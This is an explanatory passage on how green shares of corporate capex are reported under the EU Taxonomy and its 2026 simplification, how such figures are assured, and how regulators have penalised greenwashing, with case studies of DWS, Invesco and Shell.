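By the end of October 2024, 2,180 non-financial companies had reported on alignment. In 2023, the second year of reporting, they classified €250 billion of capex as aligned, 34% more than in 2022, according to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/2178* (2025). Aligned turnover grew by 25% to €764 billion. One would expect aligned capex to grow faster than aligned turnover if companies were moving towards greener activities.

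Part of the increase could have other causes, such as higher investment overall or better paperwork. Siemens attributes the rise in its aligned revenue in 2025 partly to collecting more data from suppliers about hazardous substances. Some of its products may therefore have become aligned because Siemens could now document them.

The list of activities has also grown. It now includes electrical and electronic equipment under the circular economy objective, which probably explains much of the rise in Siemens's eligible capex from 34.5% of the total in 2023 to 72.2% in 2024. Companies had to report fully on all six environmental objectives for the first time in 2025 (KPMG, 2025).

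Companies do not always define the share in the same way. Jerónimo Martins' *Annual Report 2024* defines the Portuguese food retailer's capex indicator as eligible capex divided by total capex, whereas the Commission's formula uses aligned capex. At Jerónimo Martins, 39% of capex was not eligible, so 61% was, but that figure does not show how much capex met the criteria. The retailer also restated some of its 2023 figures for buildings in Poland after adopting a stricter classification. The Commission requires restated comparative figures after a change of method like this one, as well as after a failed plan, so that an apparent rise or fall does not come from the method alone.

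Siemens also publishes an "alignment rate" for revenue, which it aims to keep above its 2024 level. In 2025 this rate was 52.0%, while the company's standard Taxonomy figure for revenue was 29.3%. The alignment rate divides aligned revenue by eligible revenue rather than total revenue, and excludes the medical subsidiary Siemens Healthineers. Siemens explains the calculation, but a reader who saw only the 52.0% figure could think that more than half of the group's sales were green. These examples come from individual companies and do not show how common such differences are.

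### The 2026 simplification

Under the rules that took effect in January 2026, a company can skip assessing minor activities if together they make up less than 10% of the denominator. It applies this limit separately to turnover, capex and opex. It must still report the unassessed amount as "non-material", name the sectors involved and explain why they are not material to its business. If opex as a whole is not material, the company can report the total without assessing any of it. On the shorter forms, a company with one aligned activity fills in 28 data points instead of 78.

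The construction group STRABAG's *EU Taxonomy* explains that eligible activities below the 10% threshold no longer need separate reporting or auditing. Their combined amount still has to appear in the summary table.

The Commission wanted companies to concentrate on the activities that make up most of their business. Checking a small activity can take as much work as checking a large one, since both must pass every test for significant harm. The reduction in work may be modest, however. EY's *EU Sustainability Developments* (2026) notes that most of the assessment process is unchanged for the remaining activities, so compliance will still take considerable effort.

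A company cannot use the threshold to raise its capex share, because unassessed spending stays in the denominator. Our cement company could leave its €20 million of diesel lorries, which are 8% of its capex, unassessed, and its aligned share would still be 26%. If it left the solar panels unassessed instead, the share would fall to 24%.

However, the threshold can raise another percentage on the new forms, the share of eligible spending that is aligned. The lorries are eligible, because road haulage is on the list, but they fail the criteria. If the company assesses them, €65 million of its €85 million of eligible capex is aligned, or 76%. If it leaves them unassessed, the figure is 100%. A company that wants to advertise a high percentage therefore has a reason to leave its worst activities unassessed.

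The European Commission says a company must assess a material activity as a whole, so it cannot leave out the parts that fail the Taxonomy's criteria. Its April 2026 notice gives the example of a construction company that puts up new buildings in six countries. Construction accounts for 40% of the company's turnover, and the buildings that meet the criteria account for 33.3%, so 83.3% of its eligible turnover is aligned. The buildings that fail are all in one country and bring in 6.7% of turnover. If the company could leave that country out, it would report 100%. A company also should not treat an activity as too small to assess under the Taxonomy if it reports that activity as a separate segment in its accounts.

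Under these limits, a company can still leave out an entire small activity. EY gives the example of a company whose five business lines bring in 3%, 4%, 5%, 8% and 80% of turnover. The company can leave out any of several pairs of the smaller lines and stay below 10%, so it could choose the ones that are likely to fail. EY adds that companies should avoid deliberately choosing harmful activities to leave out, but an outsider would struggle to prove that a choice was deliberate.

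For the 2025 financial year, companies could choose between the old rules and the new ones, as long as they said which they had used. A company that chose the new rules could print its 2024 figures in the next column as calculated under the old rules. It had to explain the difference but did not have to recalculate the 2024 figures.

### Fewer companies have to report

A separate law, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), causes the larger loss of information. It requires sustainability reports, which contain the Taxonomy figures, only from companies with a turnover above €450 million and an average of more than 1,000 employees. The law firm Gómez-Acebo & Pombo (2026) estimated that this would exempt more than 80% of the companies previously required to report.

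Member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the change into national law. According to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, a transitional exemption for the 2025 and 2026 financial years covers companies that had to start reporting for 2024 but are too small for the new scope.

Parliament and the Council argued that the largest companies affect the environment and society most and can most easily afford to report, and that smaller companies can still report voluntarily. This argument is reasonable for capex in particular, since a few large energy and industrial companies probably make much of the investment that matters to the climate. But voluntary reports from smaller companies are a poor substitute for mandatory ones, because companies with a high aligned share have more reason to publish it. Investors could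 no longer assume that the companies that report are typical of their industry.

The changes also affect banks, which publish a similar share for their loans and investments. The European Commission has removed most exposures to companies outside the reporting rules from the banks' denominator. Suppose a bank's ratio covers €100 million of loans, of which €40 million went to companies that do not have to report and €20 million of the rest finances aligned activities. Removing the €40 million would raise the bank's share from 20% to 33% without any new green loans. The new figure is arguably fairer, because the bank had no data to count those loans as aligned, but a reader comparing the two years could mistake the rise for progress. Banks and other financial companies can also skip the detailed figures until the end of 2027 if they state that they do not claim to have any aligned activities.

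The 10% threshold does less harm to the capex share than the other change, because investors can still see the unassessed amount and the company cannot use it to increase the headline figure. If a company stops reporting altogether, investors have no figure to adjust.

### Other rules on climate-related capex

Other disclosure standards let management decide more of what counts. IFRS S2, which the International Sustainability Standards Board issued in 2023 for use worldwide, requires a company to disclose the amount, rather than the share, of capex, financing or investment it has put towards climate-related risks and opportunities. It has no list of qualifying activities and no performance thresholds. Under the standard, an opportunity is something that could benefit the company, whether or not it benefits the climate. A manufacturer could count a new air-conditioner factory because hotter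 summers will increase sales, and the cement company could count a sea wall around a coastal plant.

The European standard ESRS E1, in its original 2023 version, also lets management choose which climate actions to describe. But the company must relate the significant capex and opex for those actions to its accounts, its Taxonomy figures and any CapEx plan. If the cement company announced €100 million of climate investment, a reader could see that only €65 million of its capex was aligned and look for the explanation. The wording may change, because Directive (EU) 2026/470 gave the Commission six months from March 2026 to revise the European standards and remove the least important data points.

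The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. It would have required many listed companies to report material spending that, in management's view, resulted directly from their climate targets or transition plans. There was no official list of green activities to check that view against. The SEC suspended the rule a month later because of legal challenges and stopped defending it in court in March 2025. That September, the court put the case on hold until the SEC either reconsidered the rule or resumed defending it.

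## Having the figures checked: assurance and green bond reports

The cement company calculated its 26% capex share itself, and its managers would like the figure to be high. EU law therefore requires companies under the reporting rules to hire an independent practitioner to examine their Taxonomy figures and publish a conclusion on them, a service accountants call assurance. In France, a company can choose the firm that audits its accounts, another auditor or an independent assurance body, according to *Limited Assurance Engagement* (2024), guidelines from the national audit regulator, H2A.

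### What a practitioner needs before starting

The main international standard for this work is ISSA 5000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) issued in November 2024. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025) reproduces the text. Before accepting an engagement, a practitioner must establish that four things are in place:

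- A responsible party. The company's management accepts responsibility for the figure and for the internal controls behind it, since the practitioner only checks what someone else has calculated.
- A defined subject matter. Both sides agree which information the work covers, and for which parts of the business.
- Suitable criteria, meaning the benchmarks for measuring the subject matter.
- Obtainable evidence, including access to the company's records and staff.

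If one of these is missing and the company can't supply it, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires the engagement. The practitioner must also consider whether the scope could mislead readers. For example, the cement company might ask for assurance on its solar panels alone and leave its failed projects unchecked.

Criteria are suitable if they have five qualities. "Spending on sustainability", without a written definition, can fail on all of them:

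| Quality | Meaning | Problem with "spending on sustainability" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information helps its users make decisions | An investor interested in emissions gets a total that may mix solar panels with staff volunteering |
| Completeness | The information omits nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions | The company may leave out the public grants that paid for part of the work |
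| Reliability | Different practitioners would measure the same thing in reasonably similar ways | One may count the whole price of a cleaner kiln, another only the extra cost over a standard one |
| Neutrality | The information is free from bias | Managers can include whatever raises the total |
| Understandability | Users can understand the information | Readers cannot tell whether the figure covers capex, opex or both |

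A practitioner could trace every euro of this spending to a genuine invoice and still be unable to say whether the total was right. A less thorough engagement would not help, because criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough one are unsuitable for it too.

The company can write its own definition, but the practitioner then has to consider whether managers chose it to make the result look better. A definition that included new diesel lorries because they burn less fuel than the old ones would be easy to understand and apply, but not neutral. The company must also make the definition available to readers.

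Practitioners can normally presume that criteria are suitable if they are set by law or by a recognised body that consulted widely and openly. Someone checking the gas-fired power station would therefore test it against the Commission's thresholds without asking whether gas belongs on the list. A favourable conclusion means that the company applied the rules correctly, and has no bearing on Austria's complaint about the rules.

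### Checking the cement company's capex share

CEAOB (2024), a committee of European audit regulators, issued non-binding guidelines on checking Taxonomy figures, and H2A describes many of the same steps in more detail. The practitioner first learns how the company sorts its activities and whether the process covers every subsidiary.

The next step is to reconcile the total to the accounts. The aligned, eligible but non-aligned, and non-eligible amounts should add up to the year's additions to assets in the notes to the financial statements. If the notes show €262 million and the company used €250 million as the denominator, €12 million of investment is missing. Adding it back would lower the share from 26% to about 25%.

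Reconciliation is a good check on the denominator but a poor one on the numerator. If the company relabelled €5 million of quarry spending as part of the cement-line upgrade, the total would still be €250 million and match the accounts. The practitioner has to look at individual projects to find such an error.

Checking every purchase would take too long, so the practitioner concentrates on the places where a serious error is most likely. An error is "material" if it could reasonably influence the decisions of people who use the report. For a number, the practitioner may set the limit above which an error counts as material as a percentage of the reported amount. At 5%, the limit for our company's €65 million of qualifying capex would be €3.25 million. The practitioner would plan the work around a lower limit, perhaps €2 million, because small errors can add up to a material one.

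The sample might include the largest contracts for the aligned cement line, the upgrade of the older line and a few of the solar installations. The practitioner compares each project with the written description in the Taxonomy, then checks emissions data to confirm that the aligned line meets the numerical threshold. The practitioner also examines the company's estimates and assumptions, and considers any public controversy that casts doubt on its human rights procedures.

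Shared costs, such as the price of the grinding mill, need a separate test. The practitioner checks that the method of dividing them suits the production process, that the company has disclosed the method and that the underlying sales or production data are right. If the company had switched since last year from dividing costs by output to dividing them by revenue, the practitioner should ask why, because the switch would raise the aligned part of the mill's cost from €4 million to €6 million with no change in the plant.

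The practitioner also looks for double counting. H2A lists this check under turnover, for activities that serve several environmental objectives, but the same mistake can occur in capex. For instance, the company might count a solar installation at the cement works twice, once as an individual measure and again as part of the upgrade.

The €20 million for the upgrade is the hardest amount to check, because it counts only under a CapEx plan. The practitioner can confirm that the management body approved the plan, that the budget exists and that the assumptions are reasonable. Nobody can confirm that the line will meet the criteria on time, and CEAOB does not expect practitioners to guarantee that it will. Nearly a third of the company's qualifying capex therefore depends on weaker evidence than the rest.

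Finally, the practitioner weighs the errors and writes a report. Suppose €4 million of the spending on the aligned line actually paid for a quarry road. The correct share is then 24.4%, and the error exceeds the €3.25 million limit. If the company refuses to correct it, the practitioner gives a "qualified" conclusion, describing the error and accepting the rest of the disclosures. If errors undermine the disclosures as a whole, the conclusion is "adverse". If the practitioner could not obtain enough evidence, and undetected errors could undermine the disclosures as a whole, the practitioner "disclaims" a conclusion, which means giving none.

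### Limited and reasonable assurance

The amount of this work the practitioner does depends on the level of assurance. Reasonable assurance requires more evidence than limited assurance. The EU requires limited assurance for Taxonomy figures. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) compares limited assurance to a review of financial statements, which is a lighter check than a full audit.

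| | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing risk | For a disclosure as a whole, such as the capex share | For each claim within it, such as that a purchase took place and belongs in the aligned column |
| Understanding internal controls | By asking staff | By asking staff and using other procedures |
| Testing individual transactions | Optional | A substantial part of the work |
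| Relying only on staff's answers | Possible for some disclosures | Ordinarily not enough |
| Conclusion | The practitioner found nothing to suggest a material error | In the practitioner's opinion, the information is materially correct |

Under limited assurance, the practitioner might ask the project manager what the €40 million bought and compare the answer with the budget. These checks could easily miss the quarry road. Under reasonable assurance, the practitioner would probably inspect contracts and invoices and test the controls that decide which project each invoice goes to. If a practitioner doing limited work notices a sign of a material error, however, they must investigate further.

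The negative wording of a limited conclusion is easy to misread. "We found no error" means little if the search was brief, and the amount of work varies between limited engagements. Under ISSA 5000, a limited engagement can raise readers' confidence by anything from slightly more than an inconsequential amount to slightly less than reasonable assurance would. Readers have to judge how much assurance they are getting from the practitioner's summary of the procedures. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) offers only a general outline for that summary, so the practitioner decides the details.

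The practitioner has to refuse if a company asks to switch from reasonable to limited assurance because the evidence is inadequate, or to drop a figure from the scope to avoid a critical conclusion.

### The rules after the EU's simplification

ISSA 5000 takes effect for reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025). For a company with a calendar financial year, the first report under the standard will cover 2027. In jurisdictions that use IAASB standards, ISSA 5000 replaces two older standards for sustainability work, according to Accounting Today's *IAASB adds guidance on sustainability assurance*.

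By September 2026 the UK, Australia, Brazil and more than a dozen other jurisdictions had adopted ISSA 5000 or a local equivalent, according to IAASB's *Understanding the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance 5000*. France, Spain and several other European countries were waiting for the European Commission, which is preparing an EU standard based on ISSA 5000.

In the 2026 simplification, the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union moved the Commission's deadline for adopting a limited assurance standard from 1 October 2026 to 1 July 2027. Limited assurance remains mandatory for companies that still have to report (Accountancy Europe, *Omnibus explained*, 2026). Until the Commission adopts the standard, practitioners follow national rules and, where regulators recommend or require them, the CEAOB guidelines.

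The EU had also planned to move to reasonable assurance if a study found it feasible, with standards due by October 2028. The European Parliament and the Council removed that requirement to avoid raising companies' costs. Companies had complained about assurance providers' work, and the lawmakers acknowledged a risk that providers inadvertently encourage companies to report unnecessary information. The lack of a common standard was part of the problem, so delaying it prolongs one cause of the complaints. Dropping reasonable assurance saves money but leaves the weaker check in place indefinitely, even for the largest companies, which can best afford a stronger one.

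### Green bonds and their allocation reports

Green bonds offer a second way to check spending. A company borrows money for uses it names in advance, tracks how it spends the money and publishes an allocation report, which an external reviewer may examine. The reviewer has to trace a fixed sum to a short list of projects, which is easier than classifying a company's whole investment budget.

The EU has its own voluntary label, the European Green Bond, whose rules have applied since December 2024. A company that uses it must spend at least 85% of the proceeds on Taxonomy-aligned activities. The rest is mainly for activities that have no technical screening criteria yet. CapEx plans can qualify too. Before selling the bond, the company must publish a factsheet on how it intends to use the proceeds and get a positive opinion on the factsheet from an external reviewer.

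The company then publishes an allocation report every year until it has allocated all the money. The reviewer must examine the report that follows full allocation, so an ordinary company's earlier reports may go unreviewed. The company must also report at least once on the bond's environmental impact. Reviewers must register with the European Securities and Markets Authority, which supervises them.

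The main objection to green bonds is that money is interchangeable. Suppose the cement company had planned to pay for its €40 million aligned line with its own cash. It instead sells a €40 million green bond to pay for the line and spends the cash on another quarry. Every entry in the allocation report is accurate, but the company has invested no more in green activities than it would have without the bond.

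A defender of the report could reply that the company promised only to spend the bond's proceeds on the line, and it did. That is a fair defence of the report's accuracy, but the report still can't show whether the bond led to any additional green investment. In other cases, a bond may pay for a project that the company could not otherwise afford, or make the project cheaper.

The company-wide capex share fills part of this gap. Adding another €40 million of quarry spending to the denominator would lower the cement company's share from 26% to 22%. An investor would need the allocation report as well as the capex share, because the report would leave out the new quarry and the share would not show which projects the bond had paid for.

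### Evidence on accuracy and the conflict of interest

Little direct evidence shows that assurance makes green spending figures more accurate. Comparing companies that buy assurance voluntarily with those that don't cannot settle the question, because careful companies may be more willing to pay for it. Restatement counts are also ambiguous, because a company that corrects more figures after hiring a practitioner may have poor data or a good practitioner. A better test would have a second team re-examine a random selection of figures that had already received a favourable conclusion, much as HMRC did with R&D claims.

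There is stronger evidence that it matters who pays the checker. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with private auditors who measure industrial pollution in Gujarat, India. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

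Practitioners who check Taxonomy figures have a similar conflict of interest, because the company selects and pays them and can replace one whose conclusions it dislikes. They must follow independence rules and keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand how they reached their conclusion. According to CEAOB, those who check listed companies and other "public-interest entities" must also report irregularities to the authorities if the company fails to investigate. These safeguards make misconduct riskier but don't remove the conflict of interest.

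The Gujarat reforms would be difficult to copy in full. The researchers changed several things at once, so central payment alone might achieve less. They could also check an auditor's pollution reading against a second measurement of the same chimney, whereas capex often has no single correct classification. Two honest practitioners could accept €6 million and €4 million as green spending on the same grinding mill, so it would be hard to reward either for accuracy.

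## Penalising false green claims

An assurance practitioner who finds a false figure can refuse to approve it but cannot fine the company. Many green claims never reach a practitioner, because companies make them in advertisements, fund brochures and interviews. Regulators, prosecutors and courts deal with these claims, usually after the public has seen them.

### DWS's unenforced investment policy

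DWS, the asset management arm of Deutsche Bank, told clients that its staff considered environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors when they chose investments. A policy on its US website required research analysts to include these factors in their reports and valuation models. In a magazine article that DWS paid for, a senior manager said "every" investment team used the company's ESG rating tool. DWS's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most", but the article appeared with the original wording and nobody at the company noticed.

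The main evidence in the SEC's *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023) came from DWS's own checks. In 2018 and 2019 a single employee in Frankfurt occasionally looked at research reports, without a formal process or records. In late 2020 a larger team sampled the year's research notes and found that only about 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of those on bonds mentioned ESG. Analysts could have considered ESG without writing it down, so these percentages do not show how many decisions ignored ESG. But DWS had no other way to tell, and it left both the policy and the article online.

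The SEC did not have to prove that DWS intended to deceive anyone, because the provisions it used also cover investment advisers that mislead clients through simple negligence. The SEC censured DWS's US subsidiary and imposed a $19 million penalty, which the subsidiary accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The case had started with a different allegation. Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank’s DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025) reports that Desiree Fixler, DWS's former sustainability chief, said in 2021 that the company was misleading investors by describing hundreds of billions in assets as "ESG integrated". The SEC did not find that this amount was wrong, and DWS stressed in its *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* that the SEC had found no misstatements in its financial disclosures or fund prospectuses. That does not show that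 the amount was right, because it is harder to prove that a company misstated a loosely defined total than that it ignored its own procedure.

Prosecutors in Frankfurt investigated the same conduct and fined DWS €25 million in April 2025. They objected to its claims that it was a "leader" in ESG and that ESG was "an integral part of our DNA". According to IPE, they concluded that these statements did not match reality because DWS was still changing how it worked between mid-2020 and January 2023. Simmons & Simmons' *Historically high ESG-fine in Germany for 'greenwashing'* (2025) quotes the prosecutors' principle that public statements "must not go beyond what can actually be implemented".

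The German case went further than the American one because it penalised phrases like these, which contain no number or procedure. A company might have expected the authorities to dismiss them as ordinary advertising. DWS accepted the fine for what it called a "negligent administrative offence" and admitted that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant".

### Invesco's undefined percentage

The fund manager Invesco's claim looks more like a spending share. From April 2020 to July 2022, it said that between 70% and 94% of its parent company's assets were "ESG integrated", according to Kramer Levin's *Advisory Firm Pays $17.5M Civil Penalty to Settle SEC Charges*. A case record from NYU Law shows that Invesco used the figures in marketing materials, proposals to prospective clients and presentations to the boards of funds it advised.

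Many of those assets were in index funds, for which nobody considered ESG factors. Invesco also had no formal written policy defining ESG integration, according to Net Zero News' *SEC orders Invesco to pay $17.5M over misleading investors about ESG assets*. Invesco settled the charges for $17.5 million in November 2024 (SEC, 2024).

Invesco's percentage was a share of assets under management rather than spending, but it had the same weakness as a spending share with an undefined numerator. The lack of a definition did not protect the company, because a fund whose managers never consider ESG factors is not "ESG integrated" in any ordinary sense. The SEC might have had a harder case if the disputed funds' managers had briefly checked an ESG rating before buying, because someone would then have had to decide how much attention counts as integration.

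### Products that did not match their labels

A claim about a particular product is usually easier to test. Another fund manager, WisdomTree, paid $4 million to settle SEC charges that its ESG funds had broken their own criteria by investing in companies involved in fossil fuels and tobacco, according to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Invesco $17.5 Million for Misleading ESG Investing Claims*. An investigator could compare the funds' holdings with the activities they excluded, without judging how carefully anyone had thought about ESG.

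Words such as "sustainable" are harder to check against a product because they have no agreed meaning. The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) judges them by how an ordinary consumer would understand the advertisement. In December 2025 it banned a Nike advertisement for polo shirts made of "Sustainable Material", according to the law firm SHMA (2026). Nike said that the phrase referred to recycled content and that Google's character limits left no room to explain. The ASA decided that consumers would think the shirts did no environmental harm from manufacture to disposal, and Nike had no evidence for that claim.

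Lacoste had better evidence, an analysis showing that its 2025 children's collection had a smaller environmental footprint than the 2022 one. This might have justified calling the clothes "more sustainable than in 2022", but Lacoste had advertised them as "sustainable", so it withdrew the advertisement.

The evidence also has to cover everything in the claim. In a case described in RPC's *Green claims update* (2026), a British farming body advertised the "full lifecycle emissions" of beef and milk. The ASA found the claim misleading because the figures left out everything that happens after the products are sold in shops.

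### Shell's advertisements before and after the ASA's ban

An advertisement can mislead even if every number in it is correct. In June 2022 Shell ran a poster, a television advertisement and a YouTube video saying that Bristol, or the UK, was "READY for Cleaner Energy". The television and YouTube advertisements showed a wind project and electric car chargers, and said that 1.4 million British households used renewable electricity from Shell. Shell's customer records supported the household figure, and the ASA rejected a complaint about it in its June 2023 ruling, *Shell UK Ltd*.

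The ASA nevertheless banned all three advertisements. It decided that they gave the impression that low-carbon energy made up a significant proportion of what Shell sold and invested in, when the vast majority of its business was oil and gas. The advertising codes forbid leaving out information that consumers need, and the ASA held that consumers needed to know the low-carbon share of Shell's business.

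Shell had argued that nobody would be misled, since 83% of consumers in a survey mainly associated the company with petrol. It also said that a company with many products could not be expected to describe its whole business in every advertisement. The ASA's answer to the first argument is convincing. People may know that Shell sells petrol without knowing how far it has moved towards cleaner energy, and an advertisement full of wind turbines and chargers could easily lead them to overestimate that shift.

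The ASA told Shell not to use the advertisements again in the same form. This was a mild outcome, because the campaign was already a year old.

Shell's next disputed television advertisement, from June 2024, showed a gas rig and a gas cooker as well as car chargers. On-screen text stated that 68% of Shell's global investments in 2023 included oil and gas, 23% low-carbon energy solutions and 9% non-energy products. Shell told the ASA that it had added more about its oil and gas investments after the earlier ruling. The ASA received 75 complaints but cleared the advertisement, partly because the percentages showed viewers the balance of the business. In 2025 it banned a TotalEnergies advertisement that described support for wind and solar start-ups but gave no such information.

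### Was 23% the right figure?

Some of the complainants disputed the 23% itself. In the same annual report, Shell stated that 13% of its capex was Taxonomy-aligned. The 23% came from $5.6 billion of spending that Shell classified as "low-carbon energy solutions", and it used a wider measure of capex that included investments in joint ventures and shares in other companies. Shell's definition covered energy products with a lower average carbon intensity over their life cycle than conventional oil and gas products. A product could meet this definition with a carbon intensity only slightly lower than petrol's, whereas the Taxonomy sets a performance threshold for each activity.

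Shell replied that the Taxonomy is not part of UK law, is difficult to apply outside the EU and leaves out some of the group's investments. It added that ordinary viewers would not understand terms such as "Taxonomy-aligned". In its second *Shell UK Ltd* ruling, the ASA accepted the 23% because Shell had followed international accounting standards and no rule required it to use the Taxonomy figure in an advertisement.

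The accounting standards are a weak reason to accept the figure. They can help establish that Shell spent $5.6 billion on these activities, but they include no test of whether an activity is low-carbon. The ASA's better reason was that the text was meant to tell viewers that most of Shell's investment still went to oil and gas, which was true whichever green share Shell used.

### Global Witness's complaint about Shell's capex

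The most detailed challenge to a green spending figure was a complaint to the SEC. In February 2023 Global Witness, a campaign group and Shell shareholder, asked the SEC to investigate how Shell reported capex in its "Renewables and Energy Solutions" segment. Shell had put $2.4 billion, or 12%, of its $19.7 billion capex for 2021 into this segment. Global Witness estimated in its *Complaint requesting an investigation into apparent greenwashing by Shell plc* (2023) that only 1.5% had gone to renewable energy.

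The segment included wind and solar power, but also hydrogen, carbon capture, carbon credits and the business of buying natural gas and selling it to customers. Shell listed these activities in its presentations to investors, so a careful reader could learn that the total included gas, but not how much of the $2.4 billion went on it. Global Witness showed that the segment's name had already confused people. The New York Times, for instance, had described the $2 billion to $3 billion a year that Shell planned for the segment as investment in renewable energy and "clean power facilities".

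Global Witness took its lower figure from Shell's Taxonomy disclosures, which showed $288 million of capex on solar power, wind power and work on renewable energy equipment. Dividing this by $19.7 billion gives 1.5%.

The complaint relied on Rule 10b-5, which prohibits materially misleading statements and omissions in connection with buying or selling securities. Global Witness argued that Shell had left out how much it spent on gas within the segment, which investors needed to know. It also suggested that gas might account for so much of the spending that the segment's name was misleading.

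A separate argument relied on accounting rules, under which a company's reporting segments should reflect how its managers run the business. Shell had put one executive in charge of renewable power generation and another in charge of most of the segment's trading. It had also published separate figures for wind and solar under the Taxonomy, which suggests it could have split the segment's figures for investors too. BP already reported capex on gas ($3.18 billion in 2021) separately from capex on low-carbon energy ($1.56 billion).

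Shell denied the allegation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Shell Accused of Greenwashing by Climate Group in SEC Claim* (2023). It had already said in its annual report that the Taxonomy figures gave an incomplete picture of its low-carbon work because they excluded trading, joint ventures and early-stage businesses. This is a serious objection to the 1.5% figure. Global Witness's own complaint discusses an offshore wind farm that Shell planned in the Netherlands through a joint venture, and spending on such a project could be missing from the $288 million. The calculation also divides a Taxonomy figure by a total from elsewhere in the annual report, and the two may cover different kinds of spending.

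As a measure of renewable energy, 12% is too high and 1.5% is probably too low. Global Witness's strongest point was that outsiders could not find the right figure between them without a breakdown of the segment. The SEC does not appear to have taken public action on the complaint. Regulators can decline to pursue a case for many reasons, so this does not mean the SEC found Shell's figures acceptable.

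Shell's spending has therefore produced several green shares in three years, including one for 2022 based on amounts in BusinessLIVE's *Shell ordered to change some renewable energy ads* (2023):

| Year | Green share of capex | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12% | The Renewables and Energy Solutions segment, including gas trading |
| 2021 | 1.5% | Global Witness's estimate for wind, solar and renewable energy equipment |
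| 2022 | About 17% | Renewables, biofuels, hydrogen and electric vehicle charging |
| 2023 | 23% | "Low-carbon energy solutions" |
| 2023 | 13% | Taxonomy-aligned activities |

Because the categories differ, it is not valid to compare the 1.5% with the 23%, which would suggest that Shell's green share grew fifteenfold in two years, or the 12% with the 13%, which would suggest almost no change.

BP had a similar dispute with Greenpeace. According to Morningstar's *Shell and BP among firms accused of greenwashing over renewable energy*, BP called the claim that 97% of its investment went to fossil fuels "completely wrong" and said that 30% of its 2022 capex had gone to other businesses. BP's list of these businesses included "convenience", meaning its shops, which are neither fossil fuel production nor clean energy. The 30% also included the purchase of a large biogas company, so the share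 could fall in a year without a takeover.

Formal cases about the green share of a company's own spending are rare. Global Witness called its SEC complaint "groundbreaking", a description quoted in Pillsbury's *"Groundbreaking" SEC Complaint Accuses Oil Major Of Greenwashing Its Investment Reporting* (2023). The group had an interest in saying so, but no regulator appears to have fined a company for misstating such a share. One likely reason is that companies choose and name their own spending categories. If a company discloses somewhere that its "solutions" include gas, an investigator has to prove that the name misled people, which is harder than proving that a number is wrong.

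### The EU's rule on promises

A promise is even harder to challenge, because it may not be false until the deadline passes. Shell's UK business, for example, said it aimed to invest up to £25 billion in the British energy system over a decade, with more than 75% intended for low- and zero-carbon technology. "Up to" sets no minimum, so the company could invest £4 billion, with £3.2 billion of it in low-carbon technology, and still keep to the wording.

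The EU's directive on empowering consumers for the green transition, which has applied since 27 September 2026, covers promises of this general type. It treats a claim about future environmental performance as misleading unless the company has made clear, public and verifiable commitments in a detailed and realistic plan. The plan must set measurable targets with dates and cover what the company needs to reach them, such as the allocation of resources. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and the company must make the findings available to consumers.

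Suppose our cement company prints "climate-neutral by 2040" on the bags it sells in hardware shops. Before the directive, an authority might have struggled to show before 2040 that the promise was false. Now it can ask in 2027 for the plan, the budget and the expert's latest findings, and act if they do not exist. A CapEx plan could supply some of this, but it covers only one economic activity, and the promise covers the whole company.

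The directive protects consumers, so it does not cover what the company tells investors. It may also not cover a promise only about spending. The company could keep the promise "We will spend €100 million on cleaner cement" without reducing its emissions. National courts will have to decide whether consumers would understand such a statement as a claim about environmental performance.

Enforcement has started unevenly, because member states must put a directive into national law before their authorities can normally use it against companies. RPC reported in July 2026 that the Commission had begun action against 20 of the 27 countries, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, for failing to notify it of their laws by the March deadline. Some may have notified it since.

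The EU has also retreated from a stricter proposal, the Green Claims Directive, which would have required companies to have many environmental claims verified before publishing them. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, and the final round of negotiations did not take place.

### Penalties and detection

In the UK, the ASA's rulings can stop a campaign and embarrass the advertiser, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now impose much heavier penalties. Under a 2024 law, it can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for breaking consumer law, including by making misleading green claims. The CMA has indicated that people who care strongly about the environment may count as vulnerable consumers because they are more susceptible to false green claims. A company that misleads them could therefore receive a larger fine.

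A false claim can also lead to prosecution. Since September 2025, a large organisation can face an unlimited fine if an employee or agent commits fraud to benefit it, even if its managers did not know. SHMA cites an example from government guidance, in which an investment fund promotes a "sustainable" timber company while knowing that the company's environmental credentials are invented. But fraud requires dishonesty, and the authorities in both DWS cases relied on negligence.

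American penalties for misleading ESG claims rose quickly for a time. Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG* compares DWS's $19 million penalty with earlier ones of $1.5 million for the bank BNY and $4 million for Goldman Sachs's asset management business. Even $19 million was small next to the roughly $70 billion held at the end of 2021 in the funds and accounts that included DWS's "ESG integrated" products. At a hypothetical fee of 0.5% a year on that sum, DWS would have collected $19 million in about three weeks.

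DWS probably suffered more from the investigations than from the fines. Its share price fell when the allegations became public, German police raided its offices, and its chief executive resigned after the first raid. The company has since stopped using the "ESG integrated" label and added a compulsory ESG section to its research reports. These changes are reasonable evidence that enforcement affected DWS's behaviour, but they do not show how many other companies became more careful.

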